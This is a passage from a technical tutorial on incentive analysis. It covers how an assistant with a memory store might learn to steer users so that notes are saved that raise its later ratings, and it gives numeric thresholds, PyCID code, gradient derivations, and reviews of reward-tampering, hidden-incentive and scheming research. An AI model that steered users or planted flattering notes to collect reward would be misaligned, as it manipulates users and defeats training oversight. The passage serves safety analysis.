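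Credit edges also determine how far the two replies depend on each other. According to *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026), one decision strategically relies on another if changing the second decision's rule can change which rule is best for the first. In the drawing with one agent per conversation, per-conversation reward and immediate ratings, the best rule for $A_2$ can depend on how $A_1$ produces notes. Nothing in conversation 2 can affect $G_1$, so an analyst can solve for $A_1$ first and then for $A_2$.

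Adding $S_2 \to G_1$ makes the dependence mutual, because the best notes to leave depend on how the assistant will read them in the later reply, and the best way to read them depends on how it wrote them in the earlier one. More than one combination of writing and reading policies may work, just as two people can agree on different codes. An analyst who reports an incentive should therefore state the imputed policy when the credit edge exists. The choice of policy makes no difference if there is no path to $G_1$.

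### Lessons from diagrams of reward tampering

Drawing a separate agent for each conversation does not by itself remove the incentive to influence later ones. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) shows this with diagrams of agents that can change their own reward function, the program that computes their reward. In the paper's running example, an agent moves objects around a grid. Its designers want it to collect diamonds, but its reward function mistakenly favours rocks. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects the function.

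One proposed remedy is for the agent to judge all future states by its current reward function. Its objective can then change between time steps, so Everitt and colleagues draw a separate agent for each step and label every action and reward with the agent it belongs to. They compare two designs.

In the first design, the agent takes into account that its successor will follow whatever reward function it has by then. This gives the path

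first action → later reward function → later action → later state → first agent's reward

The agent does best by avoiding the user, keeping its faulty function and collecting rocks. The path has the same three parts as the one through the memory store. The first action changes something that persists, a later action uses it, and the resulting later reward counts towards the first agent's total. The incentive therefore exists even though the agents are separate.

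In the second design, the agent chooses as if it would make all the later choices itself, using its current reward function. The later reward function then has no path to the first agent's reward. The agent has no reason to avoid the user, so the user corrects it and it collects diamonds.

For a chat assistant, the equivalent of this design would still credit $A_1$, but with an estimate of what $S_2$ would have been if the later reply had not read the new notes. This estimate could be hard to obtain, and Everitt and colleagues warn that a hypothetical objective may restrict how developers can train the agent.

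Their paper also gives the rule that if every path from a variable to utility passes through one of the agent's later actions, the agent's only reason to influence that variable is to make it more informative. In the basic two-conversation diagram, every path from $M_2$ to $S_2$ passes through $A_2$. If both replies are optimised for $S_1 + S_2$, a false note would only mislead the assistant itself, so the credit edge favours accurate notes.

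This reassurance fails if a reward model also reads the retrieved notes, because the arrow $K_2 \to S_2$ then lets the notes affect the score without going through the reply. A false note about the user's tastes could, for example, raise the score for a flattering answer. The reassurance also fails if $A_2$ follows a rule that does not maximise the same total, since a note could then steer the later reply. Even an accurate note can do harm. For example, a note may correctly record that a user gives high ratings to anyone who flatters her, which is what an assistant would need to know to exploit her.

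## Step 5: Put numbers on the diagram and compute the incentive

The diagram needs numbers to show how large an incentive is and whether it would change the reply. The numbers in this example are invented and don't describe how any real product behaves.

A user asks for comments on her business plan. The assistant can answer plainly and use the whole reply for comments, or it can steer by using part of the reply to prompt her to say how she likes to receive feedback. A background process may then save the note "prefers encouragement". If the store contains this note in conversation 2, the assistant gives a warmer reply and tends to get a better rating.

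| | Plain | Steer |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score for conversation 1, $S_1$ | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Probability that the process saves the note | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Expected score for conversation 2, $S_2$ | 0.62 | 0.78 |

Steering lowers the first score because the user gets fewer comments on her plan. The last row assumes that the expected $S_2$ is 0.80 with the note and 0.60 without it:

- Plain: $0.1 \times 0.80 + 0.9 \times 0.60 = 0.62$
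- Steer: $0.9 \times 0.80 + 0.1 \times 0.60 = 0.78$

The example makes two simplifications. It leaves out the user route from Step 3, so the first reply affects $S_2$ only through the note. It also imputes a policy to the later reply, "be warmer if the note is there", which is why the note is worth 0.20.

### When steering earns more

Let the credited return be

$$G_1 = S_1 + \lambda S_2$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight that training gives to the second score when it trains the first reply. Per-conversation reward means $\lambda = 0$. If $\lambda = 1$, both scores count equally.

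The expected return is $0.70 + 0.62\lambda$ for a plain answer and $0.60 + 0.78\lambda$ for steering. Steering therefore costs 0.10 now and gains $0.16\lambda$ later, so it wins only when

$$\lambda > \frac{0.10}{0.16} = 0.625$$

At $\lambda = 1$, a plain answer earns 1.32 and steering earns 1.38.

This calculation does not depend on the note being harmful. The numbers could have been the same if the assistant had instead asked which country the business was in, and the answer had made later advice more useful.

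### The nested counterfactual at three values of λ

The table shows the nested counterfactual for the best reply at each $\lambda$, with the memory store $M_2$ set to the value it would have had under the other reply.

| $\lambda$ | Best reply | Expected $G_1$ | Expected $G_1$ with the store as the other reply would have left it | Control incentive on $M_2$? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Plain | 0.70 | 0.70 | No |
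| 0.5 | Plain | 1.01 | 1.09 | Yes |
| 1 | Steer | 1.38 | 1.22 | Yes |

At $\lambda = 0$, the return is just $S_1$, so changing the store makes no difference.

At $\lambda = 0.5$, the assistant does best by answering plainly. The counterfactual keeps the 0.70 from the plain answer but gives the note the 90% chance it would have under steering, so the return is $0.70 + 0.5 \times 0.78 = 1.09$. Neither reply can achieve this return, because the assistant can't devote the whole reply to the plan and also draw out the remark. But the incentive exists because 1.09 differs from the plain answer's return of 1.01.

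At $\lambda = 1$, steering is the best reply. The counterfactual keeps steering's lower first score but gives the note only a 10% chance, so the total is $0.60 + 0.62 = 1.22$.

So the incentive exists for every $\lambda$ above zero, but it changes the reply only when $\lambda$ is above 0.625. *Agent Incentives* mentions a narrower concept that fits this difference, a notion of intention from Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2015). This notion covers only the variables that determine what the optimal policy does. By that standard, the note would count as intended at $\lambda = 1$ but not at 0.5, although the paper cautions that the concept lacks a proper formal definition.

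The calculation also connects to mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that separates the routes by which a cause produces its effect. Carey and colleagues point out that a control incentive amounts to a nonzero "natural indirect effect" of the decision on utility through the variable. For a switch from plain to steer, the indirect effect through the store is $+0.16\lambda$ and the direct effect is $-0.10$. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the indirect effect is $+0.08$, so the switch lowers utility by 0.02 overall.

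If a company trains a model with $\lambda = 0.5$ and finds no steering in tests, that does not show that the training rule is safe. If a product update made better use of notes and raised $S_2$ with the note from 0.80 to 0.90, steering would earn $0.60 + 0.5 \times 0.87 = 1.035$, against $0.70 + 0.5 \times 0.63 = 1.015$ for a plain answer. Steering would become the best reply even though the training rule had not changed.

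### Many later conversations

A note can last for years, so one later conversation may understate its value. Suppose training credits the first reply with all the user's later scores, but multiplies the weight by a discount $\gamma$ for each further conversation:

$$G_1 = S_1 + \gamma S_2 + \gamma^2 S_3 + \gamma^3 S_4 + \dots$$

Suppose also that the note stays in the store for good once the process has saved it, and that no later conversation creates it. Steering then raises every later score by 0.16 on average. The weights on those scores add up to $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, so steering wins when

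$$0.16 \times \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} > 0.10, \quad \text{which means} \quad \gamma > \frac{0.625}{1.625} \approx 0.385$$

The threshold is much lower than 0.625 because small gains add up. At $\gamma = 0.5$, a plain answer is still best if training counts only $S_2$. Adding $S_3$ brings the total weight to 0.75, which makes steering the better choice.

At $\gamma = 0.9$, the later scores have a total weight of 9, and steering gains 1.44 from them. A plain answer earns 0.70 in conversation 1, so steering would have the higher total even if its first reply scored 0.

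Notes don't always last, of course. If the note survives from each later conversation to the next with probability $\rho$, the total weight becomes $\gamma/(1-\rho\gamma)$ and the threshold becomes

$$\gamma = \frac{0.625}{1 + 0.625\rho}$$

If a note has a 50% chance of surviving each time, the threshold is about 0.476. If it never survives beyond conversation 2, the threshold returns to 0.625.

The note might also appear later without any steering. If each later conversation has a 10% chance of producing it, the advantage from steering shrinks by a tenth each time. This has the same effect as $\rho = 0.9$ and gives a threshold of 0.40.

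### What moves the threshold

With one later conversation, the threshold is

$$\lambda^* = \frac{\text{loss in } S_1 \text{ from steering}}{\text{rise in the probability of the note} \times \text{gain in } S_2 \text{ from the note}}$$

The corresponding threshold for a lasting note is $\gamma^* = \lambda^*/(1+\lambda^*)$. In the table, the write probabilities and the gain vary while the loss stays at 0.10.

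| Case | Probability of note: plain | Probability of note: steer | Gain from note | $\lambda^*$ | $\gamma^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.625 | 0.385 |
| Steering often fails | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 1.25 | 0.556 |
| The note usually appears anyway | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.20 | 2.5 | 0.714 |
| The write doesn't depend on the reply | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.20 | None | None |
| The note helps less | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 2.5 | 0.714 |
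| The note helps more | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.313 | 0.238 |

The incentive to steer depends on how much the reply changes the probability that the note is saved. A high probability doesn't favour steering by itself, because if the note would probably be saved anyway, the assistant has little to gain from arranging it.

A threshold above 1 means that steering earns less reward overall than not steering, even if training gives the second score as much weight as the first. But $\gamma^*$ is always below 1 if steering has any positive effect through a lasting note. A weak effect therefore offers little protection against steering when training gives many later conversations almost full weight.

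The note could also lower the later score. If $S_2$ were 0.50 with the note and 0.60 without it, steering would never be the better choice. The assistant would still have a control incentive for any $\lambda$ above zero, but it would gain from keeping the note out of the store.

The loss in the first score may be the least certain of these numbers. Drawing out a remark might take only one friendly question at the end of a full answer. If that lowered $S_1$ by only 0.02, the threshold would fall to 0.125. The question might instead please the user and raise $S_1$ to 0.72, which would make steering the best reply at $\lambda = 0$. The store would then fill with the same notes as a side effect, without any control incentive on it.

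Restoring the user route changes the threshold too. Suppose the steering question irritates the user and lowers $S_2$ by 0.06, whatever the store contains. Steering then gains only $0.10\lambda$ overall, and the threshold rises to 1. If the question instead makes her fonder of the assistant and raises $S_2$ by 0.04, the threshold falls to 0.5. The indirect effect through the store is $0.16\lambda$ in both cases, so an analyst who looks only at the store would calculate that incentive correctly but could still predict the wrong reply.

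### How much data it takes to see the difference

The gap at $\lambda = 1$ is only 0.06, and single ratings are noisy. Suppose each score is 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 otherwise, and the expected scores are the probabilities of a thumbs-up. The gap between the two average returns then reaches twice its standard error after about 950 users have received each kind of reply. Without the later score, the gap of 0.10 in favour of a plain answer reaches twice its standard error after about 180 users have received each kind.

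Including the later score adds noise along with the incentive, so a small training run might never teach the assistant to steer. The noise offers little protection in a product with millions of users. The calculation also assumes that the assistant tries both replies often enough to compare them, and a model that almost never steers would need far more conversations to do so.

### The same calculation in PyCID

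*PyCID* (Fox, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) introduced a free Python library for building and analysing causal influence diagrams. The latest release is version 0.8.2, from September 2023, according to GitPedia's *Pycid*. The code below uses the syntax from the Causal Incentives project's *PyCID* documentation for that version, which requires Python 3.8 or later. The code leaves out the nodes between $M_2$ and $S_2$ because the imputed policy fixes what happens there.

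```python
import pycid

REPLIES = ["plain", "steer"]

def build(lam):
    edges = [("A1", "S1"), ("A1", "W1"), ("W1", "M2"),
             ("M2", "S2"), ("S1", "G1")]
    if lam > 0:
        edges.append(("S2", "G1"))      # the credit edge
    cid = pycid.CID(edges, decisions=["A1"], utilities=["G1"])
    cid.add_cpds(
        A1=REPLIES,
        S1=lambda A1: 0.70 if A1 == "plain" else 0.60,
        W1=lambda A1: pycid.bernoulli(0.1 if A1 == "plain" else 0.9),
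        M2=lambda W1: W1,
        S2=lambda M2: 0.80 if M2 == 1 else 0.60,
        G1=(lambda S1, S2: S1 + lam * S2) if lam > 0 else (lambda S1: S1),
    )
    return cid

for lam in [0, 0.5, 1]:
    cid = build(lam)
    print(lam, pycid.admits_ici(cid, "A1", "M2"))
    for reply in REPLIES:
        value = cid.expected_utility(context={"A1": reply})
        print(reply, round(value, 3))
```

`admits_ici` applies the path criterion for an instrumental control incentive. It should return `False` at $\lambda = 0$ and `True` at the other two values. For the three values of $\lambda$ in order, the expected returns for plain and steer should be 0.70 and 0.60, 1.01 and 0.99, and 1.32 and 1.38. `cid.solve()` returns the best decision rule.

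The code leaves out the credit edge when $\lambda = 0$ because `admits_ici` checks only the graph. If the edge stayed in the graph with a weight of zero, the function would return `True` for a model with no incentive.

Code from older tutorials may fail because, since version 0.7, the argument names in each function must match the names of the parent nodes exactly, including capitals. The examples in the 2021 paper use lower-case arguments, such as `lambda a, p` for parents named `A` and `P`. The documentation also recommends installing the library in its own virtual environment. This is sensible because newer versions of pgmpy, a library PyCID builds on, once caused bugs, and the developers had to tie PyCID to an old version, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of pycid*.

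PyCID can find optimal policies, compute expected utilities and check the graph for four kinds of incentive, but it can't measure the size of a control incentive. Fox and colleagues listed that measurement as a likely extension, along with the support for structural causal models it requires, but neither appears in the release notes.

The library has functions that compute the value of information and the value of control, but the value of control is a poor substitute for the effect of the reply through the store. In the example, an assistant that could set the store directly would answer plainly and still have the note, which would give it a return of 1.10 at $\lambda = 0.5$ and 1.50 at $\lambda = 1$. The value of control is therefore 0.09 at $\lambda = 0.5$, where the effect through the store is 0.08, and 0.12 at $\lambda = 1$, where the effect is 0.16.

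For this example, there is a simple way to get the nested counterfactual from PyCID. Replace the edge from `A1` to `W1` with an edge from a new chance node, `A1_copy`, which takes the values "plain" and "steer" with equal probability, and make `W1` depend on that node instead. Then

```python
cid.expected_utility(context={"A1": "plain", "A1_copy": "steer"})
```

should give 1.09 at $\lambda = 0.5$. The trick works because the write affects the return only through the store. If the user also saw a "Memory updated" notice, the write would affect $S_1$ as well, and the result would mix the two effects.

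The incentive functions cover only diagrams with one decision. To let both replies vary, one can use the Step 4 drawing with one agent per conversation and have PyCID search for Nash equilibria, which are combinations of rules where neither agent would gain by changing only its own rule. The search would show which pairs of replies are stable, but not how much of the first agent's return depends on the store.

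## Step 6: Checking whether training respects the boundary between conversations

Per-conversation reward means $\lambda = 0$, but a training program may have no setting called $\lambda$. Its value depends on how the program runs conversations, how it computes updates, and how the company chooses which model to release. The analyst has to check all three, because any one of them can make the second score count towards the first reply.

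### Drawing the training set-up

Training scores rollouts, which are runs of the model that the training program starts and records. If the program gives each rollout a fresh memory store and throws away whatever the model writes, the edge $W_1 \to M_2$ is missing during training, even though it exists in the product. Training then can't teach the assistant to plant notes for later, no matter how it credits the scores. So the diagram to check is the one for the training set-up, and it may differ from the diagram for the product:

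- If each rollout is a single conversation with ready-made notes, nothing the model writes in one rollout reaches another. Williams and colleagues trained their models this way.
- If simulated users come back for several conversations and the program carries the store over, the write edge exists.
- If a company trains a chat assistant with memory on live users, as Cursor does with its coding agent, the product's own store links the conversations, whether or not the training team thought about it.

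OpenAI describes updates in which the model writes new responses to prompts. If some of the prompts come from real conversations and include retrieved notes, training combines these new responses with notes that an earlier version of the assistant helped to produce. The version in training can learn to exploit those notes, but its own notes won't appear in a prompt until the company collects new data.

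A missing write edge rules out the incentive, but training that never shows the later effects of a note can't discourage harmful notes either.

### The term that per-conversation reward drops

Suppose the write edge does exist in training. The mathematics of the update then shows exactly what per-conversation reward leaves out.

Let $\theta$ stand for the model's weights and $\pi$ for the policy they produce. The probability of a particular history of two conversations is a product:

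$$P_\theta(\text{history}) = \pi(A_1 \mid Q_1, K_1)\;\pi(A_2 \mid Q_2, K_2) \times (\text{everything else})$$

"Everything else" covers the user, the store and the ratings. Their behaviour depends on the replies but not directly on $\theta$. For any probability, $\nabla P = P\,\nabla \log P$, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. With $\pi(A_i)$ as shorthand for the probability of the reply given what the model reads, the gradient of the total expected score is

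$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}[S_1 + S_2] = \mathbb{E}\big[(\nabla \log \pi(A_1) + \nabla \log \pi(A_2))(S_1 + S_2)\big]$$

Multiplying out gives four terms. The one that pairs $A_2$ with $S_1$ is zero if $S_1$ is final before conversation 2 starts. By then $S_1$ is a fixed number, and the average of $\nabla \log \pi(A_2)$ over the possible replies is $\sum_a \pi(a) \nabla \log \pi(a) = \nabla \sum_a \pi(a) = \nabla 1 = 0$. This leaves

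$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla \log \pi(A_1)\, S_1] + \mathbb{E}[\nabla \log \pi(A_2)\, S_2] + \mathbb{E}[\nabla \log \pi(A_1)\, S_2]$$

Per-conversation reward multiplies each reply's gradient by that conversation's score only, so it keeps the first two terms and drops $\mathbb{E}[\nabla \log \pi(A_1)\, S_2]$.

A change in the weights can raise $S_2$ by improving the model's answers given the notes and user it meets in conversation 2, or by changing which notes and what sort of user it meets there. The dropped term is the second effect, so per-conversation reward keeps only the first.

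In the running example, let $p$ be the probability that the assistant steers in conversation 1, and let $\theta$ be a single number with $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. Then $\nabla \log \pi$ is $1-p$ for steering and $-p$ for a plain answer, and the two terms for the first reply are

$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla \log \pi(A_1)\, S_1] = p(1-p)(0.60 - 0.70) = -0.10\,p(1-p)$$

$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla \log \pi(A_1)\, S_2] = p(1-p)(0.78 - 0.62) = +0.16\,p(1-p)$$

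With per-conversation reward, the push towards steering is $-0.10\,p(1-p)$, so training moves the assistant away from it. Restoring the dropped term changes the push to $+0.06\,p(1-p)$, and training moves towards steering. If the second score has weight $\lambda$, the push is $(0.16\lambda - 0.10)\,p(1-p)$, which changes sign at $\lambda = 0.625$, the threshold from Step 5. Because of the factor $p(1-p)$, a model that almost never steers would learn to steer slowly. At $p = 0.01$, the push towards steering is about 0.0006, compared with 0.015 at $p = 0.5$.

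If the program resets the store and the user carries nothing over, $S_2$ is independent of $A_1$. The dropped term is then zero on average, so crediting $S_2$ to the first reply adds only noise.

The derivation suggests where to look for leaks in the program. A late rating is the easiest leak to miss, because the later conversation's effect is then already inside $S_1$, in a term that per-conversation reward keeps. The program may also use a value function, which is a learned estimate of the reward still to come. If it treats a user's conversations as one stream and does not mark where each one ends, this estimate will include $S_2$ even if nobody decided to credit it.

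### When the decision is the choice of the whole policy

There is a serious objection to all this. The same weights write both replies, so perhaps the real decision is which weights to have. Draw a decision node $\Pi$ for the whole policy, with arrows to $A_1$ and $A_2$, and let utility be all the reward that training hands out. A path now runs

$$\Pi \to A_1 \to W_1 \to M_2 \to K_2 \to A_2 \to Y_2 \to F_2 \to S_2$$

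and it exists under per-conversation reward too, because conversation 2 still has a score. A policy that steers collects 1.38 over the two conversations, and one that answers plainly collects 1.32. If training finds the policy with the most reward, it should find steering.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers the same objection in his report *Scheming AIs* (2023), that training would reinforce whatever leads a model to give up some reward now to get more later. His understanding, which he calls hazy, is that some reinforcement learning algorithms do not reinforce it, and that this may well be the default.

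The gradient calculation supports him. The path from $\Pi$ exists, but it can shape the model only if some process selects for effects along it. For each process that changes or chooses the model, the analyst should ask what it can vary and which number determines the variations it keeps. A gradient update under per-conversation reward adjusts the probability of each reply according to that conversation's score. It never compares a whole policy that steers with one that doesn't. In the example, it settles on plain answers and a total of 1.32, although a policy with a total of 1.38 exists, so this optimiser does not maximise total reward.

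The objection may hold for another optimiser. A company that tries out two finished models and releases the one with better ratings is comparing whole policies, so the drawing with $\Pi$ is the right one for that choice. The objection therefore doesn't defeat the analysis, but it does mean that a product needs a separate diagram for each optimiser.

### A test with the structure of a memory store

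One can test whether a short-sighted learner really passes up available reward. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) built very simple environments for this purpose in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in an algorithm's inputs that its own behaviour causes, such as an assistant's notes changing what it later reads.

Krueger and colleagues add terms that influence diagrams lack. An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve performance. It is revealed to a learner if that learner, with enough capacity and training, would learn the behaviour more often than chance, and hidden if the learner acts as though the incentive were absent. A learner may also fail to pursue a revealed incentive, perhaps because the task is too hard. Krueger and colleagues point out that the work of Everitt and his co-authors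 identifies which incentives are present, while in practice developers often only hide them. A hidden incentive can be revealed when somebody changes the training algorithm.

The main test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own past. In each round, the agent either defects or cooperates, and its reward depends on this choice and on its choice in the round before:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
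|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 1/2 | 0 |

Each time the agent cooperates, it lowers its reward by 1/2 in the present round and raises it by 1 in the next. An agent that always cooperates gets 0 per round, and one that always defects gets −1/2. Krueger and colleagues want the agent to care only about the present round, so defecting is the intended behaviour in this test, and cooperating is the failure, corresponding to steering in the running example.

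The environment's state is the agent's previous action, $s_t = a_{t-1}$, so it is a one-bit memory store. Each action overwrites it, and its content changes the next reward.

| | Krueger and colleagues' test | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| What persists | Previous action, $s_t$ | Note in the store, $M_2$ |
| Reliability of the write | Certain | 0.9 if the assistant steers, 0.1 if not |
| Loss now | 0.50 | 0.10 |
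| Expected gain next time | 1.00 | 0.16 |
| Weight on the next reward above which the investment pays | 0.50 | 0.625 |
| Can the decision-maker read what persists? | No | Yes, if the system retrieves it |

The main difference, shown in the last row, is that the test's state affects the reward directly and is hidden from the agent, while a stored note usually affects the reward through a later reply. The test therefore also resembles the branches of the user route that bypass the later reply.

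The basic learner was a policy with one adjustable number, trained with REINFORCE, the standard algorithm that estimates the gradient above from sampled actions. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor on future reward to zero, which is per-conversation reward with each round as a conversation. By the earlier calculation, the push towards cooperating should be $-0.50\,p(1-p)$, where $p$ is now the probability of cooperating. As this predicts, the learner learned to defect, even though always cooperating would have earned more in every round but the first.

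They also built a supervised learning version, in which a program predicts two random quantities that both average zero. The correct prediction is zero for both, but guessing above 0.5 for one makes the other easier to predict at the next step by removing its randomness. Ordinary gradient descent passed this test as well.

These learners are tiny, which helps with this question. If a one-parameter policy can find the behaviour but doesn't, the algorithm must be hiding the incentive. The result is much weaker evidence about a language model that can reason about its own training.

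### How the incentive comes back

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, weights included, and randomly adjusts training settings such as the learning rate. The learners were still as short-sighted as before, and selection used only the reward on the last step of each interval. Even so, learners in large populations often came to cooperate. Larger populations and shorter intervals made cooperation more common, because there were more unusual learners to select from and selection happened more often.

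Part of the explanation is that the selection step reflects a longer stretch of time than the learners' own updates do. A learner that cooperated earlier in the interval is in a better state at the end. To isolate this mechanism, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer copy of REINFORCE that optimised the total reward over an interval. Cooperation appeared again, but only when the interval was longer than one step.

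Population-based training produced cooperation even when it selected after every step, so there must be another cause as well. Suppose five agents are all cooperating for a reward of 0, and one switches to defecting. It gets 1/2, and the selection step copies it over another agent. At the next step, the original defector gets −1/2 because its own last action was defection. The copy gets 1/2 because the last action in its environment was cooperation, so it is copied over the original. One step later, the last action in both environments was defection, so both defectors get −1/2 and fall below the cooperators. Defection can't take over because an agent that defects now has usually defected a step earlier too, which lowers its current reward.

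That correlation can mislead even an algorithm that has no outer loop. Q-learning estimates the average reward that follows each action, then mostly chooses the action with the higher estimate. An agent that mostly repeats its last action gets most of its data from repeated actions, so it compares the reward for cooperating twice in a row (0) with the reward for defecting twice in a row (−1/2). Krueger and colleagues tested a version of Q-learning that ignored future reward, and in 3 of the 5 runs they show in the main text, the agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time.

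The result was less dramatic in the larger set of runs. Q-learning failed in 10 of 30, and only from a special starting point that included one artificial memory of a bad round. Without that memory, the agent always learned to defect. Still, the failures persisted when runs lasted 50,000 steps instead of 3,000.

A company could run into the same problem with logged ratings if the logs mix an assistant version that steers with one that doesn't, and an analyst averages the ratings by style of reply. Replies in the steering style will come mostly from users whose stores already contain helpful notes, so the style's average rating will include the effect of those notes.

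### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping, which separates an investment from its return. Several learners rotate through several copies of the environment, so the learner that cooperates moves on and another collects the benefit. If there are more learners than steps in a selection interval, no learner revisits a copy before the next selection.

In both unit tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen without an outer loop. An exception was a population of 10 with selection after every step, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping also stopped every Q-learning run from settling into mostly cooperating.

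Context swapping did not work in a more lifelike simulation of a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing people an article raised their interest in its topic, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but it also made users' interests drift faster and further and changed the mix of users more quickly. The extra drift appeared only among learners with an accuracy above 60%, so weaker learners apparently couldn't exploit the incentive. Adding context swapping didn't noticeably change the drift. Without population-based training, swapping mainly made learning worse.

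Krueger and colleagues attribute the failure of swapping in their simulation to the copies of the environment growing apart, so that what works in one may not work in another. This is a concern for an assistant with memory, because its users differ from the start and their memory stores become more different with each conversation. The simulation is crude, as they acknowledge, but the failure is a reason to test swapping on the actual product before relying on it.

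### An A/B test that rewards steering

Few chat companies are likely to evolve populations of hundreds of assistants, but many compare versions on live users before a release. Such an A/B test is an outer loop, and whether the later score counts toward a version's result depends on a detail of the test's design.

Suppose a company in the running example tests two versions of the assistant, and each user has two conversations. One version always answers plainly in conversation 1, and the other always steers. In conversation 2, both follow the same rule, "be warmer if the note is there". The company releases the version with the higher average score.

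| Assignment | Version | Conversation 1 | Conversation 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By user | Plain | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| By user | Steer | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| By conversation | Plain | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| By conversation | Steer | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.65 |

If the company assigns each user to one version, the steering version scores higher, 0.69 to 0.66, because the version that planted the note also benefits from it. If the company instead applies context swapping to users, tossing a coin before every conversation to choose the version, either version may find a note that the other caused. Both then average $(0.62 + 0.78)/2 = 0.70$ in conversation 2, so they differ only by what steering loses in conversation 1, and the plain version scores higher, 0.70 to 0.65.

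The test by user can favour steering even when every gradient update used per-conversation reward, and it favours steering more the longer it runs. With the lasting note from Step 5, a test of one conversation per user would put the plain version ahead by 0.10, while a test of ten conversations would put the steering version ahead by about 0.13. A company that runs longer tests to look beyond first impressions would strengthen this effect.

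Assigning by user is common because people would notice if their assistant changed character from day to day. Meta's test of heart reactions worked this way, and OpenAI also ran an A/B test before it released the GPT-4o update. Assigning by conversation also has a drawback, because a version that works to learn what its users need would lose in the same way.

Such a test chooses among a handful of candidates, while training makes a great many small adjustments, and Carlsmith expects outer loops to exert much weaker pressure in some set-ups. If steering lowers the reward for the first conversation by 0.10, the updates will tend to remove it before any test takes place. The danger is greater when steering doesn't lower that reward. If both replies scored 0.70 in conversation 1, per-conversation reward would favour neither, and two candidates might differ by accident in how they leave notes.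 The A/B test by user would then be the only process that favours one over the other, and it would select steering by 0.74 to 0.66.

| Optimiser | What it varies | What it responds to | Does $S_2$ count towards the first reply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient updates, per-conversation reward | Probability of each reply | Score of that conversation | No, if scores are final in time |
| Gradient updates, user-level return | Probability of each reply | All the user's scores | Yes |
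| Myopic Q-learning | Preferred action | Average reward seen with each action | Sometimes, through correlation |
| Population-based training | Weights and training settings | Reward at the end of an interval | Often |
| A/B test by user | Which model to release | Average over each user's conversations | Yes |
| A/B test by conversation | Which model to release | Average over separate conversations | No |

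Researchers have also trained memory writes directly on the quality of later answers, which puts $S_2$ back on purpose.

### What counts as an episode

In reinforcement learning, an episode is the unit over which training adds up reward, and people often assume that a system has no reason to care about anything beyond it. Carlsmith argues that the word has two meanings. The intuitive episode is the natural unit that developers chose to reward and call an episode, such as a game of chess or a chat with a user. The incentivized episode is the stretch of time whose outcomes training actively punishes a model for failing to optimise. Consequences outside it have no causal influence on the model's updates.

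For an assistant with per-conversation reward, the conversation is the intuitive episode. It is also the incentivized episode only if none of the leaks above exists. Developers can misidentify the incentivized episode even in familiar cases. In a standard language model, the computation at one word also feeds into the predictions of later words, so training rewards the model for preparing those predictions. The incentivized episode is therefore longer than a single word, even though training scores each prediction separately.

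Training can only reward effects that occur before the run ends. If training starts in January and ends in July, no update can depend on what happens in August. This rules out a direct incentive to plant notes for next year if the company trains the model once, but not if it keeps updating the model on live users.

A comment under the online version of Carlsmith's section defines an episode in a way that fits influence diagrams well. The mediators are all the variables $X$ on a path $A \dashrightarrow X \dashrightarrow R$ from some action to some reward, and the episode is "roughly the convex hull of those mediators", meaning the smallest region of time and space that contains them all. This uses the path criterion to find the boundary instead of assuming it. With immediate ratings, the mediators for $A_1$ are the user's reaction, the rating and the score, and the episode ends with conversation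 1. With a late rating, the mediators also include $M_2$ and the whole chain through conversation 2. In the example of the thread that a user reopens on Friday, the episode includes Wednesday's separate conversation, regardless of how the developers label it.

Because the definition depends on the diagram, an analyst who misses an arrow will also draw the episode too small. Carlsmith recommends looking closely at the training process and running experiments as well.

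### Goals that reach further than the reward

If the check succeeds, and no update or release decision ever depends on a later conversation's score, training puts no direct pressure on the assistant to influence later conversations, though the assistant could still end up trying to.

In Carlsmith's example, training rewards a model for collecting gold coins within ten minutes. The model might learn the goal of getting coins within ten minutes, or of getting as many coins as possible over all time. Both goals can earn the same reward, and training may produce the second because it is simpler or because the model happened to form it first. Similarly, an assistant rewarded for pleasing a user in each conversation could learn the goal of pleasing users in general. In a product with memory, that goal would give it a reason to leave notes for later conversations.

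*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) begins to measure how such tendencies arise, using the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the equation relates the change in a trait's average level under selection to the trait's covariance with reproductive success. In training, reward takes the place of reproductive success. The researchers trained a model on school mathematics problems and tracked features of its internal activity. A feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with the direction in which the feature later changed, although the size of the change varied.

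The running example follows the same rule. The push $-0.10\,p(1-p)$ equals the covariance between steering and the first score. If steering raised $S_1$, as in one variant in Step 5, that covariance would be positive and steering would become more common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a formal framework for measuring such pressures, to find out which ones make misaligned traits more common.

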